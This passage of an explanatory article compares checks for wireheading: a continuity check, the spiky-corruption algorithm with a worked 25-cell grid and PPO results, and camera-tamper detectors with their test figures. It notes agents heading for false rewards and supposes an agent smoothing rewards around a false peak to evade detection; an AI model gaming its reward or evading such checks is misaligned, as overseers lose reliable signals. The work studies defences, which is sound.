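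The engineer sets a precise boundary for the continuity check by choosing the speed bound and the noise allowance, but this boundary differs from Armstrong's. Pressure can rise at the same rate under a dome of any size, so the check would give the same result for the small domes, which are wireheading, and for the dome around the Earth, which is not.

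## How have similar checks performed when tested?

Campolo's post reports no experiment. The closest evidence comes from two methods that other researchers developed independently. One compares neighbouring states to look for false rewards, and the other warns security staff when somebody has covered a surveillance camera.

### Spikes in the reward

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, by Jason Mancuso and three co-authors, appeared the year before Campolo's post. It adds to the corrupt reward model described earlier the assumption that true reward changes smoothly from one state to the next, while false reward sticks out. To make this exact, the authors need a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two states, and three conditions:

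- At least one state is honest.
- The true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them: $|\dot R(x) - \dot R(y)| \le d(x,y)$.
- Every corrupt state breaks this rule more, when compared with the honest states alone, than any honest state does when compared with all states.

The simplest way to measure how much a state breaks the rule is to count the other states whose observed reward differs from its own by more than the distance. The detection algorithm uses this count as follows:

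1. Count every state's violations and sort the states from most to fewest.
2. Take the next state on the list and count its violations again, ignoring states already marked as corrupt.
3. If it still has any, mark it as corrupt and return to step 2. If it has none, stop.

Under the three conditions, the algorithm finds all the corrupt states and no others. The third condition puts every corrupt state ahead of every honest one in the list. When the algorithm reaches a corrupt state, all the honest states are still unmarked, so the corrupt state still has violations and the algorithm marks it. When it reaches the first honest state, only honest states remain unmarked. Their observed rewards are their true rewards, which satisfy the distance rule, so the algorithm finds no violations and stops.

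The authors tried this on a grid of 25 cells called "Corners". The agent starts at the bottom right, and the cell worth most is at the top left. Distance is the number of moves between two cells, counting only horizontal and vertical moves. These are the observed rewards:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
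| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 (start) |

The two 11s are false, and the true reward in both corners is 6. E1's reward exceeds E2's by 5, although the cells are only one move apart, so this pair breaks the rule. E1 also breaks it when paired with E3, E4, E5, D1, D2, D3 or C1, which makes eight pairs. E1 and B1 don't break it, because they are three moves apart and their rewards differ by only 2.

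By symmetry, A5 also has eight violations. The start is the only cell that conflicts with both corners, so it has two. Fourteen other honest cells have one each, and the remaining eight have none. The algorithm therefore marks the two corners and moves on to the start. The start's only violations were with the corners, so it now has none, and the algorithm stops with the right answer.

It can also repair the reward. For each corrupt cell $x$, the authors substitute the lowest value that the distance rule allows,

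$$\max_{y\ \text{honest}} \left[\dot R(y) - d(x,y)\right].$$

D1 is worth 7 and is one move from E1, so E1 must be worth at least 6. No other honest cell gives a higher minimum, so E1's repaired reward is 6, which happens to be its true reward.

A repaired reward is never higher than the true reward, and rewards in uncorrupted cells don't change. So if one of the best routes avoids every corrupt cell, it keeps its full value and every worse route still scores lower. The best policy for the repaired rewards is then also a best policy for the true ones.

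A learning agent doesn't start with a list of every cell, so the experiments in "Wireheading and discontinuity" ran the algorithm on the cells visited in each episode and kept a growing list of corrupt ones. This requires a much stronger third condition, which must now hold along every path the agent might take. The experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared training with and without detection. A second grid, "OnTheWay", has two more false 11s on the best routes.

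| Grid | Training | Final observed reward | Final true reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Ordinary, on observed reward | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| Corners | Ordinary, on true reward | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
| Corners | With detection, on observed reward | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |
| OnTheWay | Ordinary, on observed reward | 73 | 48 | 4,194 |
| OnTheWay | Ordinary, on true reward | 64 | 64 | 45,310 |
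| OnTheWay | With detection, on observed reward | 64 | 64 | 94,380 |

The totals are consistent with episodes of eight moves. An agent that heads straight for a false corner collects three 6s and then five 11s, for a total of 73, but its true reward is 6 on every move, or 48 in total. The best route runs roughly along the diagonal and collects $6+7+7+8+8+9+9+10 = 64$.

With detection, the agent found the best route in both grids, but it took 1.81 and 2.08 times as many episodes as training on the true reward. The authors warn that these episode counts are noisy. When they gave the detecting agent the true reward, it needed only 1.03 and 1.14 times as many, so most of the delay occurs only when there is corruption.

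The guarantee doesn't cover OnTheWay, because every best route there crosses a corrupt cell. The repair still worked because each corrupt cell on the diagonal is next to a cell worth 9. This makes its repaired reward 8, which is high enough for the best route to stay the best.

Two grids of 25 cells are weak evidence, and the method depends on choosing the right distance. If we multiplied every distance in Corners by five, neither corner would break the rule and the algorithm would find nothing. If we halved every distance, neighbouring cells with uncorrupted rewards of 9 and 8 would break it. Rescaling the reward also means rescaling the distance.

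The method also needs enough states with accurate rewards to identify a state whose reward is wrong. In the earlier example, the kitchen and the shower have observed rewards of 0 and 1. If the distance between them is short, each room has one violation, with the other room. The third condition then fails, and the algorithm can't tell which room's reward is wrong.

The agent in these grids also can't choose how its reward is falsified, because the false cells are fixed. An agent with more control could raise the rewards around a corner too, so that they rose gradually to the false peak without breaking the rule.

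### Covered surveillance cameras

Intruders sometimes cover a security camera, turn it away or put it out of focus, and engineers have built detectors for this since at least 2006. These detectors are the closest working counterpart to a check for a robot covering its lens.

One early detector, which Ribnick, Atev and colleagues described in *Real-Time Detection of Camera Tampering*, keeps the last ten seconds of video and the two minutes before that. It measures how much each recent frame differs from each older frame, and takes the median, $D_{\text{between}}$. It also takes the median difference between pairs of older frames, $D_{\text{long}}$, which indicates how much the scene varies anyway. The score is

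$$\log\left(\frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{long}}}\right).$$

The detector calculates this score for colour, for brightness and saturation, and for the direction of edges in the picture. It raises an alarm if the three scores together are high enough. A bus that fills the view for three seconds affects fewer than half the recent frames, so it hardly moves the median. A hand has to cover the lens for about five seconds to set off the alarm.

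Ribnick's group considered simple frame-to-frame comparisons inadequate. They pointed out that tampering lasts and can begin suddenly or smoothly, whereas many sudden changes are harmless and brief.

In a test on 19 hours of video containing 20 cases of tampering, the detector missed one case and raised five false alarms. Four of the false alarms came when a light went off and the picture stayed dark until the camera adjusted. Lowering the thresholds by a quarter let the detector catch all 20 cases but increased the false alarms to 23. Raising them by half reduced the false alarms to four but made the detector miss seven cases.

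Busy scenes can cause false alarms too, because crowds and large vehicles hide the background, and swaying trees or rippling water keep changing the details that a detector compares. False alarms are a problem even when a person is supposed to check every one. Sağlam (2009) observed in *Adaptive Camera Tamper Detection for Video Surveillance* that operators who get too many start ignoring them.

Lee, Lee and Lim (2015), in *Unified Camera Tamper Detection Based on Edge and Object Information*, tried to reduce false alarms by looking at edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. Their program builds up a picture of the background, cuts out moving objects, and calculates what fraction of the background's edges has disappeared:

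$$\text{edge disappearance rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{background edge pixels still visible}}{\text{all background edge pixels}}.$$

If the background has six edge pixels and three are still visible, the rate is 0.5. The program raises an alarm when the rate stays well above its own average for a few frames. The required margin depends on how many edges the background has, since a dark street has fewer than a sunlit one.

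The program detected 111 of 115 cases of tampering (96.5%), and 95.7% of its alarms in those tests were correct. It raised one false alarm in 51.1 hours of video without tampering, which included two 24-hour recordings. That is a rate of 0.47 a day, but one alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A detector that averaged two false alarms a day would raise at most one in that much video about 7% of the time.

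Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier detectors for all three kinds of tampering raised more than 106 false alarms a day. The 106 figure is based on only two alarms in about 27 minutes of video, so the improvement over those detectors is real but its size is very uncertain.

They also had to handle a weakness of any reference that updates itself. If a cover stays on the lens, the covered picture gradually becomes the reference, and the alarm stops. In their tests this could happen in about half a minute. Their program therefore locks the alarm once it has lasted 20 seconds, and only an operator can clear it.

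*A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) reports less favorable results. Mantini and Shah treated tampering detection as a forecasting problem. For each frame, they calculated how far a feature of the picture, such as its number of edges, had moved from a reference based on recent frames. They then fitted a statistical model to predict this gap from its previous values. They tested ten features on 24 hours of video with artificial tampering added.

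The best feature for detecting covered lenses measures how much the picture's entropy, or randomness, differs from the background's. With the best fixed threshold, it caught about 37% of covered frames and wrongly flagged about 8% of normal ones. Since most frames were normal, nearly two-thirds of the flagged frames did not show a covered lens.

This conflicts with the 96.5% figure from 2015 less than it seems to. Mantini and Shah counted frames, while the 2015 study counted whole cases of tampering, and a detector can catch a case by noticing only part of it. Mantini and Shah also used one constant threshold because they wanted to compare features rather than build the best detector.

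Of the features compared, the difference between two backgrounds taken a short time apart was the most predictable during normal operation, but it caught only 23% of covered frames and wrongly flagged 12% of normal ones. To be useful for a continuity check, a quantity has to change smoothly while the camera works and change a lot when somebody covers the lens.

### Results from 2026

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, ran something close to Campolo's check as one of their baselines. It raises an alarm when the average brightness jumps by more than 80 levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, between two frames. Another baseline compares all the pixels with a clean reference. Their own detector looks mainly for a loss of fine detail together with a moderate change in brightness, and never updates its reference during an alarm.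 They generated 80 short clips of each kind, and these are the shares that set off an alarm:

| Method | Lens covered | Lighting changed | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in average brightness | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Pixel difference from a clean reference | 99% | 100% | 31% |
| Their own detector | 94% | 10% | 4% |

The brightness check could not detect the artificial covers at that threshold, because they changed the average by only 24 to 40 levels. The lighting changes were 70 levels, so any threshold low enough to catch the covers would also have flagged the lighting changes. Campolo's sensor function for a camera contains every pixel, not just their average, so the pixel comparison is a fairer stand-in for it in that respect. The pixel comparison caught nearly every cover but also reacted to every change of lighting.

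The new detector did well on clips with the properties it looks for and badly on others. On the University of Houston's *UHCTD*, which adds artificial tampering to real video from two outdoor cameras, it flagged 2 to 3% of tampered frames and 4 to 5% of normal ones. Only 22 of the 576 cases of tampering had the properties it looks for.

Ma and colleagues also trained part of a neural network on video from one of these cameras. On later days from the same camera, the network caught 89% of tampered frames and wrongly flagged 4.9% of normal ones, which would be about 70 minutes of normal video a day. On the other camera, it couldn't catch any tampering at any threshold without flagging more than 5% of normal frames.

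Checks on still pictures have scored higher. Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*, took 3,600 pictures with an outdoor camera over ten days, half of them blurred, rotated or blocked. A set of rules based on eight normal pictures classified 90.5% of the test pictures correctly, and a neural network classified 99.75% correctly. The network was trained on 1,200 abnormal pictures of the same place, and needs a new set of training pictures if anyone moves the camera. When Ma and colleagues applied their check for covered lenses to pictures from this project without adjusting it, it detected between 20% and 39% of the blocked lenses and flagged fewer than 1% of normal pictures.

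A tampering detector trained for one fixed camera can now work fairly well on that camera, but nobody has shown that it will work on another. The tests are also limited because no public dataset has continuous video of people physically tampering with cameras.

### What each method takes to be smooth

| | Campolo's check | Spiky corruption algorithm | Camera tamper detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should change smoothly or stay stable | Sensor readings over time | True reward across neighbouring states | Features of the picture, compared with a recent background |
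| What an engineer must supply | The speed bound and the size of the noise | A distance that suits the reward | Clean video and thresholds, sometimes with examples of tampering |
| What comes out | An alarm | A list of corrupt states and repaired rewards | An alarm |

On the Corners grid, a reward that varies smoothly across states also varies smoothly over time, because the agent covers a distance of at most 1 per move. The true reward can therefore change by at most 1 per move. When the agent steps into a false corner, the reward jumps by 4 or 5, so a limit on how fast the reward can change would also catch this.

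While the agent stays in the corner, it receives a reward of 11 every time, so the readings contain no further jump. If it leaves, the reward drops as sharply as it rose, and the jump alone isn't enough to tell whether the high or the low reward was false. The spiky corruption algorithm can tell, however long the agent has stayed, because it compares the corner with many other cells.

Camera-tampering detectors look at changes over time, as Campolo proposes, but the successful ones compare the current frame with a stored reference, not just the previous frame. This would be harder on a cleaning robot, because its camera moves and the background changes with every turn. The neural networks also lack part of the appeal of Campolo's idea, because they have to be trained on examples of the tampering they are supposed to find.

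Repairing the reward requires more information than raising an alarm does. The agent in Corners always knows which cell it is in, so it can work out the cell's correct reward from the neighbouring cells. A robot that navigates by camera can't tell where it is once it covers the lens, so it would need another source of location, such as a count of its wheel turns, for its reward to be repaired in the same way.
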